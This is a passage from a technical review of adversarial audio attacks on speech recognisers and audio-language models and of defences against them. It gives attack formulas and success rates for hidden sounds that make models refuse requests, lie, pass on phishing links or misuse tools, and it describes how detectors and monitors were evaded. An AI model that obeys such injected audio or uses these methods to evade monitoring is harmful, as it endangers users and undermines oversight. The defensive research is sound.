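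weight of entry k = exp((g_k − d_k)/τ) / sum over all entries j of exp((g_j − d_j)/τ)

Here d_k is the distance between the sound's features and entry k, g_k is random noise, and τ, which they set to 10, controls how evenly the weights are spread. (Their printed formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, so this is the standard version.) If a codebook has three entries at distances of 1, 2 and 4, their weights without the noise are 38%, 34% and 28%. A tiny change to the sound shifts these percentages slightly even when the nearest entry stays the same, so the optimiser can calculate which changes help. The model still receives a single entry, as in normal use.

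### Working with any question

A sound optimised for the instruction "transcribe this meeting" may fail when the user asks for a summary. Chen and colleagues therefore optimised each sound over 100 different instructions, some typed and some spoken, and tested it on 100 others. Attackers similarly optimise a sound over many simulated rooms so that it will work in a new one.

They also tried to control the model's attention. When a language model produces a word, it gives a numerical weight to each earlier part of its input, and these weights determine how much each part contributes. In failed attacks, the user's instruction drew attention away from the recording. The researchers added up the weights on the recording and averaged the total over the reply and the layers of the model. They called this W and charged a penalty when it fell below a minimum κ:

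attention penalty = max(κ − W, 0)

They set κ to 0.015. If W is 0.010, the penalty is 0.005, and if W is 0.020, it is zero. The whole attack minimises:

average loss on the target reply + distance from a natural echo + 50 · attention penalty

The middle term keeps the altered recording close to a version with ordinary reverberation. The program divides the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with a short echo pattern, which starts as a real room impulse response and changes during optimisation.

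Experiments on one model, Voxtral-Mini, measured the effects of varied training instructions and the attention penalty. Sounds optimised for a single context worked in 18% to 65% of new contexts, depending on the misbehaviour. Sounds optimised with varied instructions worked in more than 77% for every misbehaviour. The attention penalty raised the success rate of these sounds by 1 to 14 percentage points, and that of sounds optimised for one context by 11 to 33 points. Varied training therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Attention to the recording also rose without the penalty, so it may be partly a result of a successful attack as well as a cause.

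### Results on 13 models

The researchers tested six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming not to hear the audio, refusing a normal request, stating something false, passing on a phishing link, taking on a different persona and using a tool without permission. For the first five, they made 13,000 attempts across 13 models. Three language models judged the replies, and the average success rate for each misbehaviour was between 84% and 94%.

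SpeechGPT was a clear exception, with rates between 15% and 42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, whereas the other two discrete-token models have more than 16,300 each. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small codebook gives the optimiser too few options. This is plausible but weak support for using fewer tokens as a defence, because SpeechGPT also differs from the other models in other ways. A smaller codebook may also discard useful detail.

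Only three models could use tools. The table shows how often they carried out an unauthorised action. It gives two figures where the researchers tried two wordings of the target reply.

| Action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a chosen web search | 99%, 100% | 92%, 91% | 96%, 91% |
| Download a chosen file | 100%, 86% | 83%, 78% | 95%, 89% |
| Read the calendar and email it to the attacker | 95% | 83% | 59% |

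The paper's headline range of 79% to 96% comes from this part of the study, where the calendar attack averaged 79% and the web search attack averaged 96%.

Voxtral-Mini did better on the calendar attack because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. A manufacturer could require confirmation for every sensitive action. The confirmation would have to come from outside the attacker's recording, since the recording can include a spoken "yes", as Esposito and colleagues showed with Alexa.

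Other tests on Voxtral-Mini suggest the attack also works in less than ideal conditions. Success rates stayed above 63% with recordings of only 7.5 seconds, and at 64% or more when the audio was optimised on just 20 instructions. When the researchers made the model's word sampling much more random, the success rate fell fastest for tool misuse but stayed above 60% for the other misbehaviours.

Long recordings are harder to exploit. On Gemma-3n, altering 15 seconds of audio worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the success rate to 89%, so an attacker who speaks for half a minute in a long meeting could still succeed.

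It is less certain that people would hear no change. Chen and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB or more and a PESQ of 3.16 for speech, but they calculated these scores against a version of the recording that already had echo added, so the scores do not reflect the echo itself. They report no listening test. In the study by Huang and Toda, people rated adversarial clips with a similar PESQ well below the originals. Users who hear the echo might reasonably assume the recording was made in an echoing room, which may be enough for the attack.

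### Microsoft's and Mistral's agents

Chen and colleagues then sent their sounds to three commercial voice agents, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. They could not compute gradients through these services, so they used sounds built using openly released versions of the models. For each misbehaviour, they selected 50 sounds that had worked on their own computers. The table shows how often these sounds also worked on the agents.

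| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a normal request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers had the matching open model for the first two agents. For Voxtral Small, they reused sounds optimised only against Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The lower success rates fit the earlier finding that perturbations transfer poorly, and an exact web address was especially hard to reproduce. Still, 41% of the reused sounds caused tool misuse. An attacker may therefore be able to use one open model to attack others in a product line that share its encoder.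 Sounds still transferred poorly between unrelated model families.

These rates apply to sounds that the researchers had already seen succeed, though a real attacker could make the same selection. The tests were easier than a real attack because the researchers defined the agents' tools themselves and reused the definitions from their local tests. However, the services presented those tools to the models in an unknown format.

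CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* says the researchers notified Microsoft and Mistral before publishing. According to Futurism, Mistral did not answer a request for comment from *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft thanked the researchers and pointed out that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers often build such models into applications and can use Microsoft's tools and guidance to add further protection.

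Microsoft is right about the test, because Chen and colleagues sent audio files directly to the models and did not test a phone, a smart speaker or a complete application. Futurism's opening scenario, in which a background video takes over a smart speaker, therefore goes beyond the evidence. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker in a room would alter the computed echo pattern, and the study does not show whether the attack would still work. Feng and colleagues mention a separate attack on audio-based models, by Sadasivan and colleagues (2026), that was designed to better withstand physical playback. The direct test is realistic for uploaded recordings, however. In its statement, Microsoft leaves protection to developers and does not say whether any of the suggested layers would have stopped these sounds.

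### Attempts to stop the injection

Chen and colleagues tried several defences, including two that need no access to the model's internals. One was a prompt for Voxtral-Mini that explained the attack, showed an example and told the model to ignore injected instructions. The attack's success rate usually fell by less than 7 percentage points, though it fell further when the attacker wanted a refusal or a phishing link. A text warning evidently does little once the audio has made the attacker's reply the most probable one.

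Another defense was to ask the model to compare its reply with the user's request and report any mismatch. This caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of normal replies. It worked better on obviously malicious replies but almost never caught a model that falsely claimed it could not hear, perhaps because an assistant might say that for innocent reasons.

Two other detectors checked whether the reply depended on fragile details of the sound. One hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random normal recording, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The other detector used distortions from WaveGuard, a detector made for speech recognisers, and its AUC stayed below 0.6. Chen and colleagues suspect that such distortions do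 not remove a perturbation shaped like an echo.

Monitoring attention worked much better. For each reply, the researchers subtracted the attention weights on the user's instruction from those on the recording, throughout the model. They reduced these differences to a few dimensions and trained a simple classifier to separate attacks from normal use. The classifier caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

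The precision would be much lower in everyday use, where attacks are rare. If half of the test recordings were attacks, these figures imply a false alarm on about 1.9% of normal recordings. Among 100,000 recordings with 100 attacks, the detector would catch 93 attacks and raise about 1,900 false alarms. A company could not block every flagged request, but it could ask for confirmation before a flagged request used a tool. The detector would also need access to the model's attention weights, which a developer using the model through an online service may not have.

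Chen and colleagues then tried to evade this detector by lowering κ from 0.015 to 0.01, so that the sound drew less attention. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed 31% of attacks instead of 7%. This was a mild adaptive attack, since it changed only one setting. An attacker who included the detector's score in the optimisation might evade detection more often, but the researchers did not try that.

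## Experiments on filters and detectors

Retraining a speech recogniser takes a lot of computation, and a company that buys its recogniser from a supplier may not be able to retrain it. Many researchers have therefore tried to protect a finished model by filtering its input or rejecting suspicious sounds, and some change the model's internal calculations while it runs. These defences usually stop the attacks that existed when their designers tested them. Far fewer stop adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a specific defence. A filter can also remove part of what an ordinary user said, and a detector can reject a genuine command.

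### Comparing two transcripts

Carlini and Wagner's sounds stopped working when they added a little random noise, whereas ordinary speech usually survives such changes. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, turned this difference into a detector:

1. Transcribe the incoming audio, x.
2. Transform the audio slightly to get a second version, g(x), and transcribe that too.
3. Count the single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. This is the character error rate.
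4. Flag the audio if the rate exceeds a threshold.

In one example, Google's research recogniser Lingvo transcribed an adversarial clip as "hey google". After four of the five transformations tested, it transcribed the speaker's actual words, "this is no place for you". The two transcripts have 10 and 24 characters, so at least 14 edits separate them and the character error rate is at least 14/24, or 0.58. This is above the thresholds for Lingvo, which were between 0.26 and 0.48. An ordinary clip whose transcript changed from "open the door" to "open the dor" would score 1/13, or 0.08.

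The five transformations were:

- rounding every sample to one of 64 levels
- lowering the sampling rate and then filling in the missing samples
- weakening the lowest and highest frequencies
- reducing the sound to its strength in 80 mel frequency bands, then estimating a new waveform from those strengths
- linear predictive coding, which describes each short window of speech by a simple model of the vocal tract and then synthesises the speech again

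Hussain and colleagues tested these on 100 clips from each of four attacks, along with the originals. Depending on the transformation, detection accuracy was 98.5% to 100% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 99% to 100% for Qin and colleagues' masked sounds, and 95% to 100% for Qin and colleagues' room-simulated sounds. Accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, for a universal perturbation that only garbles speech. Its transcripts still resemble the original words, so the transformation changes them less.

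This detector leaves the transcript of an accepted command unchanged, but it can raise false alarms and has to run the recogniser a second time. The two runs can happen in parallel, and the transformation itself took at most 0.8 seconds on a processor that needed 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech. For Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked sounds, the researchers could set a threshold that caught nearly all attacks without flagging any of the clean clips. But there were only 100 clean clips, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would flag none of them about one time in twenty.

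### Attacking WaveGuard

Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own detector. An attacker who knows about it has to make both versions of the audio produce the target phrase t:

minimise loss(x + δ, t) + loss(g(x + δ), t), with the peak of δ below a limit

The table shows how loud the perturbation was relative to the speech and how accurate the detector remained. Half of the clips were adversarial, so 50% is no better than guessing.

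| Transformation | Perturbation's peak relative to the speech | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −45.3 dB | Not applicable |
| Weakening low and high frequencies | −44.1 dB | 50% |
| Rounding | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| Mel bands | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| Mel bands | −23.5 dB | 84% |
| Mel bands | −15.1 dB | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding | −29.4 dB | 86% |
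| Linear predictive coding | −23.5 dB | 72.5% |
| Linear predictive coding | −16.7 dB | 50% |

The frequency filter barely helped, since the attacker needed only 1.2 dB more to get past it. The detector's AUC fell to 0.11 against rounding, which means the adversarial clips usually gave more consistent transcripts than ordinary speech.

Mel bands and linear predictive coding did much better. Defeating the mel-band detector required raising the perturbation's peak from about 0.5% of the speech's peak to about 18%. Hussain and colleagues conclude that people would hear this, which is likely, but they judged it by decibels and did not run a listening test. Their attack also did not use masking, which might hide some of the extra noise. The adaptive tests covered only DeepSpeech, with sounds supplied as files. Chen and colleagues later found that WaveGuard's distortions barely detected AudioHijack.

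The result for linear predictive coding depended on how well the researchers attacked it. When a transformation has no convenient gradient, an attacker can run it normally but compute the gradient as if it changed nothing. Hussain and colleagues tried this shortcut first, and the detector caught every attack, even when the perturbation had a higher peak than the speech. They got past the detector only after writing a differentiable version of the transformation.

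### Checking the beginning against the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, proposed a detector that doesn't alter the sound. It transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should nearly match for ordinary speech. The full transcript of one ordinary clip was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half came out as "then good bye said the raps". The full transcript of an adversarial clip was "this is an adversarial example", but its first half came out as "thes on adequate".

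The detector's AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was about 0.93 on both LibriSpeech and Common Voice, and it reached 0.969 in one test that used the first four-fifths of the recording. It also caught all the *CommanderSong* samples that Yang and colleagues tested. They left out one-second commands because such clips are too short for a meaningful comparison. This is a serious limitation for voice assistants, because many commands are only a few words long.

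Yang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time. Building the two halves separately and joining them failed completely. Optimising the whole recording and its first half together did better, cutting the AUC to 0.61 when the attacker knew where the detector would split the recording. When the detector chose the split point at random, the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.89, and the researchers concluded that this version was robust.

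*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) overturned that conclusion. It re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, of which Yang and colleagues' was the only one for speech. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the original tests because the attack had sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness. An attacker who can add any amount of noise should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original speech.

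Their own attack was close to the one that Yang and colleagues had tried:

minimise loss(whole recording, target phrase) + loss(first part, beginning of the target phrase)

To handle random splits, the researchers made the attack work for splits at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the recording at once, and found that it then worked at points in between. The attack succeeded every time. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 on a scale that runs up to 32,768, compared with 41 without the detector, so evading the detector raised the peak by only 1 dB.

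Because Yang and colleagues had not released the code for the earlier attack, Tramèr and colleagues could not find out why it had been weaker. They also at least partly defeated the other twelve defences, although nearly all of the designers had run adaptive attacks themselves. An adaptive test by a defence's designers is much better than none, but if their attack fails, it may only have been a weak attack. The check on unlimited loudness takes little effort and can reveal some mistakes in the attack.

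### Detecting a loudspeaker

Void, a detector that Samsung researchers presented in 2020, tries to determine whether a person or a loudspeaker produced a sound, without using the transcript. Loudspeakers change how a voice's power is spread across frequencies, and Void checks for that pattern. It could catch a plain recording of "open the door", which WaveGuard would accept because the transcript is correct and stable. It doesn't help when somebody uploads a file to an audio-language model, because no loudspeaker in the room plays the sound.

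Rejecting speech from a loudspeaker also blocks people who have a good reason to use one, such as someone who speaks through a communication device or controls a smart speaker over an intercom. The owner's voice can also trigger a false alarm if the room or the microphone distorts it. An attacker who knows what Void measures could choose a better loudspeaker or adjust the frequencies of the recording to compensate. Tests of such a detector should therefore include playback equipment that its designers did not use to develop it.

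### When attacks are rare

As with the attention-based detector for AudioHijack, false alarms can far outnumber real attacks, and the problem gets worse as attacks become rarer. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary commands, and that one command in 100,000 is an attack. Among 10 million commands there are 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 commands, which is 99,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is:

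95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.00095

That is about one genuine alarm in 1,050. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary command in 105,000. A test with 100 clean clips cannot establish such a low rate. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need to run about 315,000 ordinary commands with no false alarms. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant's false-alarm rate must be extremely low. They prefer the mel-band transformation partly because, at such rates, it caught more adaptive attacks than the other transformations.

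A manufacturer can improve these odds by running the detector only on requests that could do harm. Suppose one command in 1,000 opens a door or spends money, and every attack uses one of those commands. Of 100,000 commands, 100 would be sensitive, including one attack. The same detector would then raise about one false alarm for every attack it caught, and asking the owner to confirm the flagged requests would be a minor nuisance.

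### Cleaning the sound before recognition

A filter avoids the problem of false alarms because it treats every recording the same way. If it works, the recogniser transcribes the speaker's real words and the owner never learns of the attack. But the filter can damage ordinary speech.

Yang and colleagues measured how four treatments of the audio affected transcription errors on Common Voice, using a version of DeepSpeech that got 27.5% of words wrong without treatment. Smoothing each sample with its neighbours made almost no difference. Halving the sampling rate raised the error by 13%, and rounding the samples raised it by 56%. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild sound, raised the error rate the most, to 57.6%, and still failed to restore the original words in adversarial clips.

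Against adaptive attacks, the three simpler treatments failed between 90% and 100% of the time, though the attacker needed a louder perturbation. Its peak was about −21 to −26 dB for smoothing and the lower sampling rate, compared with about −36 dB without a defence. Rounding raised the peak to −9.5 dB, a third of the speech's own peak, but most of this apparent protection probably came from the design of the attack. Yang and colleagues' attack changed each sample only in whole rounding steps, so any change had to be fairly large. Hussain and colleagues did not impose this restriction and needed only −36.7 dB against even coarser rounding.

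*Dompteur*, the masking-based defence mentioned earlier, aims only to make attacks audible. It removes sound below the masking threshold and frequencies outside the main range of speech. The noise that listeners heard came from an adaptive test, in which the designers used their knowledge of the filter to attack it. The filter also removes some detail that a recogniser may have learned to use, so the designers trained their recogniser on filtered speech to keep it accurate. A company therefore cannot simply add the filter to a finished model.

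AudioPure uses a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into clean sound in small steps. It adds enough random noise to the recording to drown out the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The main setting is the amount of noise, since too little leaves part of the perturbation in place and too much hides the speech itself, so the model may replace a quiet consonant with a different one. The AudioPure paper includes adaptive attacks and reports better results than earlier defences, but its tests used short commands from a fixed list, and recognising these is easier than transcribing whole sentences. Adaptive attacks on AudioPure are also hard to run well, because the attacker has to compute gradients through many steps that involve random noise, so a low success rate may again be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

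### Random noise with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing is unusual because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model picks one command from a fixed list. The defence runs the model many times on the same recording, adds fresh random noise each time, and outputs the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of that answer under the noise and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. A theorem then guarantees that no perturbation smaller than R can change the winner:

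R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared sample values. The theorem holds for every possible attack below that size, so no adaptive attack can break it.

The guarantee may cover very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose σ is 0.01 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the probabilities are 90% and 10%. Then R is 0.005 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.0128. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of that size evenly over the 80,000 samples of a five-second clip, each sample changes by about 0.000045, or about 1.5 units on the 16-bit scale, which runs up to 32,768. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the undefended DeepSpeech had a median peak of 41 units. A peak is higher than a typical value, but most real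 attacks would still fall well outside the guarantee.

A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate shows only that a small perturbation cannot change it. The certificate is not useful for echoes or short delays, which can change the sample values a great deal while the words stay the same. A company can only estimate p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

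Noisy copies of a long request may all produce slightly different transcripts, leaving none with a clear majority. A system can instead line up the transcripts and vote on each word. This may work well in practice, but the simple theorem doesn't cover it.

Adding more noise increases R but makes ordinary speech harder to recognise. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of accuracy for a single noisy copy, without voting. Their weakest noise setting raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 2.6% to 7.3% on clear LibriSpeech recordings and from 5.3% to 21.3% on more difficult ones. Their strongest setting raised it to 27.9% and 58.1%, respectively. Voting over many copies might recover some of the lost accuracy, but it multiplies the computation.

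### Neural audio codecs

A neural audio codec uses trained networks to compress speech and rebuild it. Like the discrete-token models described at the start, it rounds its internal features to entries in a codebook. Most codecs use several codebooks in turn, each to round the remainder left by the previous one. Suppose a feature is 7.3. A first codebook with entries 0, 5 and 10 rounds it to 5, which leaves 2.3. A second with entries −2, 0 and 2 rounds that to 2, so the codec rebuilds the feature as 7. If a perturbation had changed the feature to 7.4, the result would still be 7. More codebooks would make the speech more accurate but could also preserve the perturbation.

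Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested three neural audio codecs on small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They first garbled 1,000 LibriSpeech clips without accounting for the codec or aiming for a particular phrase. The table gives the word error rates.

| Treatment | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
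| Clean speech, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attack, then DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attack, then Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The conventional codecs, MP3 and Opus, harmed wav2vec 2.0 more than the attack did, at least at the very low bitrates in this test. The neural codecs helped both recognisers. With Mimi, wav2vec 2.0's error rate was only 1.3 percentage points higher than on clean speech without a codec, so the codec itself must have added few errors. The best results often came with an intermediate number of codebooks, as the example suggests.

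Prescott and colleagues then took the codec into account, at first with the same shortcut that had failed against linear predictive coding. A perturbation five times as strong raised Whisper's error rate to 76.8% without a codec, but the rate was only about 7% with each of the neural codecs. Knowing about the defence even seemed to weaken the attack. Such a result should make testers suspicious, because an informed attacker can always fall back on the uninformed attack. The researchers checked the optimiser and found that it had made little progress.

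The researchers therefore replaced the rounding, for the gradient calculation only, with a weighted average of the codebook entries, much as Chen and colleagues did against discrete-token models. This attack did much more damage when the codec used a small or intermediate number of codebooks, and the advantage of an intermediate number mostly disappeared. A company that had chosen its codec settings from the earlier tests would have optimised them for an attacker who didn't know about the codec. An even stronger attack may be possible, since the researchers used one fixed schedule for all codecs. Their attacks also aimed only to garble speech, so the results don't show whether an attacker could get a chosen command through a neural codec.

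*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, published two months later, did try to make models produce chosen outputs, but from audio compressed with the conventional codecs used by phone calls, messaging apps and streaming services. Its attack, CodecAttack, converts a recording into the internal features of EnCodec, a neural codec, perturbs them before any rounding, and turns them back into sound. During optimisation it often compresses the result with Opus at a random bitrate, much as attackers on smart speakers simulate random rooms.

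An attack that alters EnCodec's features made three open audio-language models include the attacker's chosen text in their answers 85.5% of the time after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. The tests covered three uses, including a banking agent and an interview screener. In a direct comparison on Qwen2-Audio, an attack on the waveform succeeded at most 26% of the time, although it had the same training with Opus and an equally strong perturbation. EnCodec's decoder turns feature changes into mostly low-frequency sound, so 88% of the perturbation's energy was below 4 kHz, in the range that codecs preserve best, compared with 70% for the waveform attack.

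Stronger compression made the attacks less successful. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the banking attack worked 82% of the time after Opus compression at 128 kilobits per second, but only 36% at 16 kilobits per second. The AAC codec stopped nearly all the banking attacks on the other two models. However, the attack had not been trained on AAC, so a company can infer little from this result about an attacker who knows that AAC is in use.

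The attack needs full access to the model, and sounds made for one of the three models did not work on the others. It worked only about 21% of the time when the carrier was Mandarin speech and the system's instructions were in English. In the Qwen2-Audio comparison, the perturbation had about a quarter of the carrier's power, so people would probably hear it.

Neither study tested an attacker's chosen command against a neural codec that rounds its features before the sound reaches the model. That would be the obvious next experiment, because such codecs did best in Prescott and colleagues' first test and CodecAttack avoids the rounding step when it builds its sounds. The evidence is less favourable for the conventional codecs that calls and apps use today, so a company should not count them as protection.

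### Changing the model's activations

Djanibekov and colleagues' main proposal is to intervene inside the model rather than change the audio. They first built spoken jailbreaks by adding a computed perturbation to 246 harmful questions in three synthetic voices. These worked 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 92% on LLaMA-Omni. Without the perturbation, or with random noise in its place, neither model gave a harmful answer.

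The defence is based on the assumption that the perturbation acts mainly through a small share of the model's neurons. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activation (its output for a given input) differed between the adversarial and clean recordings, averaged over the clip. They then replaced the activations of the most affected neurons with those from the clean recording. They applied this method, which they call activation patching, to either the part of Qwen2-Audio that encodes sound or its language model.

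| Defence | Attacks blocked | Word error rate on clear speech | Usefulness of answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 2.6% | 6.77 |
| Ordinary noise-removal program | 99.2% | 3.4% | 6.28 |
| White noise, weakest setting | 97.6% | 7.3% | 5.96 |
| Patching 10% of neurons in the sound encoder | 99.9% | 2.9% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of neurons in the language model | 96.3% | 3.2% | 6.80 |
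| Patching 20% of neurons in the language model | 99.1% | 3.7% | 6.83 |

The table's columns for patching the language model describe two different systems. In the test where patching blocked nearly every attack, the researchers took the replacement values from the original, unperturbed recording. A real assistant never has that recording, and if it did, it could answer that instead. In the test on ordinary speech, where the answers stayed as useful as before, the researchers used a more realistic version that estimates the clean recording with the noise-removal program. The table therefore doesn't show how many attacks the realistic version would block.

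The count of blocked attacks could also include meaningless answers, because a program judged safety by looking for phrases such as "Sure" or "I'm sorry". One variant, which added a constant to 0.1% of the neurons in the sound encoder, blocked 100% of attacks by this measure. It also raised the word error rate on clear speech to 86%, so the model could no longer recognize most of what people said.

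Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their defence withstood a very capable attacker, one with full access to the model. But that attacker optimised the sounds against the model without the patching, and the paper reports no attack on the patched version. An adaptive attacker could include the noise-removal program and the patching in the optimisation, and *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* shows that neural denoisers can be attacked. The defence also triples the computation for each answer, which a company would have to justify for every ordinary request.

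## Retraining models on the sounds that fooled them

Filters and detectors leave a recogniser's mistakes in place and try to keep dangerous sounds away from it. Adversarial training tries to remove the mistakes. Developers attack their own model, pair each sound they build with the correct transcript, and train the model on these pairs. Formally, they look for model parameters θ that solve:

minimise over θ: average over recordings x of [ maximum over δ, no larger than ε, of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

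Here y is the correct transcript and ε limits the size of the perturbation δ. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack that searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the model's loss on the correct transcript. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked recordings.

Suppose one version of a model has a loss of 0.1 on a clean recording and 3.0 on the worst perturbed copy, while another has losses of 0.2 and 0.8. Ordinary training favors the first version because it is slightly better on clean speech, whereas adversarial training favors the second. Adversarial training therefore often somewhat reduces accuracy on clean speech.

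### The cost of finding the worst perturbation

Developers cannot compute the worst perturbation exactly, so they approximate it. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) describes one common method, projected gradient descent. At each step, the program changes the perturbation to raise the loss, then shrinks it if it exceeds a size limit. If the limit is 0.1 and a step brings the size to 0.125, the program multiplies every sample of the perturbation by 0.8. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the model, so training with a ten-step search takes about 11 times as much computation.

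Searching for adversarial examples takes more computation for speech than for images. Much research on images uses 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, which contain 3,072 numbers, whereas a five-second clip contains 80,000 samples. A recogniser also has to output a sequence of words, and forcing it to output a chosen phrase can take thousands of steps. Olivier and Raj's targeted attack on Whisper's medium model took about 25 minutes per clip. At that rate, one pass through the 28,539 clips of LibriSpeech's 100-hour training set would take one graphics processor about 16 months, and the sounds would go out of date as training changed the model. Untargeted searches are much shorter, but a developer who wants protection against loudspeaker attacks also has to simulate rooms during the search.

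The cheapest approximation takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Suppose three input values have gradients of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.3. The method changes the values by +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, which raises the loss by about 0.3 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.78. Random changes of the same size would lower the loss about as often as they raised it.

A one-step attack may be too weak to fool current recognisers. Aravindhan G and colleagues tried it on Distil-Whisper, a smaller model derived from OpenAI's largest Whisper model. At a stated signal-to-noise ratio of 19 dB, it raised the word error rate only from 2.1% to 6.4%. Olivier and Raj's longer search raised the largest Whisper model's rate from 1.6% to 34.1%, with a perturbation less than a hundredth as powerful relative to the speech. The two studies used different models and clips, but the gap is wide. A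 developer who retrained such a model on one-step examples would mostly be training it on sounds it could already handle.

### Better recognition in noise

Retraining can improve a model in several ways, and each needs its own test. The model may recognise speech better in ordinary noise, such as that of a kitchen. It may resist the attack used in training. Testers can check this only by running the attack again on the new model, because they computed the old sounds to fool the old one. The model may also resist attacks that were not used in training. Better recognition in noise does not guarantee either kind of resistance. Whisper, for example, performed well in ordinary noise but poorly under attack.

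The evidence on noise is fairly good. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained a recogniser on small batches of data. After each ordinary update, they computed one-step perturbations for the same batch and updated the model again on the perturbed examples, with the original labels. They perturbed the spectral features rather than the audio, raising or lowering every feature value by the same amount. Some of the resulting features may not match any sound that a loudspeaker could play.

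Their main test used Aurora-4, a collection of newspaper sentences read aloud, with added noise and recordings from different microphones. They also combined the method with teacher–student training, in which a model trained on clean speech guides a second model that receives noisy versions of the same recordings. The table gives the word error rates.

| Test speech | Ordinary training | With adversarial examples | Teacher–student | Teacher–student, random changes | Teacher–student, adversarial examples |
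|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% | 2.86% | 3.62% | 3.08% |
| Noisy | 6.08% | 5.84% | 5.49% | 5.69% | 5.42% |
| Different microphone | 6.41% | 5.79% | 5.25% | 5.60% | 4.89% |
| Noisy, different microphone | 18.11% | 14.75% | 15.80% | 14.89% | 13.09% |
| All test speech | 11.05% | 9.49% | 9.70% | 9.48% | 8.50% |

The adversarial examples helped most in the hardest condition but made recognition of clean speech slightly worse, adding about one wrong word in 330. The ordinary training set already included noisy speech, a standard precaution, so the improvement was in addition to any benefit from that.

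The random changes are a useful control because they added the same amount of training data. They lowered the overall error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the adversarial examples. In the hardest condition, though, they produced about a third of the improvement that the adversarial examples did, so some of the benefit there came simply from training on altered data.

Gains were smaller on CHiME-4, which includes real recordings from buses, cafés and streets. The error rate on the real recordings fell from 30.6% to 28.8%. The method helped consistently on CHiME-4 only when the perturbation was smaller than the one that worked best on Aurora-4, so developers need to tune the perturbation size for their own data.

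Sun and colleagues wanted to improve recognition of natural speech and did not attack the retrained model. Their results support adversarial training as a way to cope with noise and unfamiliar microphones but provide no evidence that it stops hidden commands.

### Retraining wake-word detectors

Adversarial training is more practical for a wake-word detector because the detector is small and has to recognise only one phrase. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), an overview of such detectors, reports that retraining a detector on one-step adversarial examples drastically reduced both false alarms and missed wake words, though it does not quantify the reduction. In another study it reviews, researchers instead added a penalty to the training loss to make the model less sensitive to small changes. This worked better than retraining on adversarial examples when the speaker was far away or the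 room was noisy.

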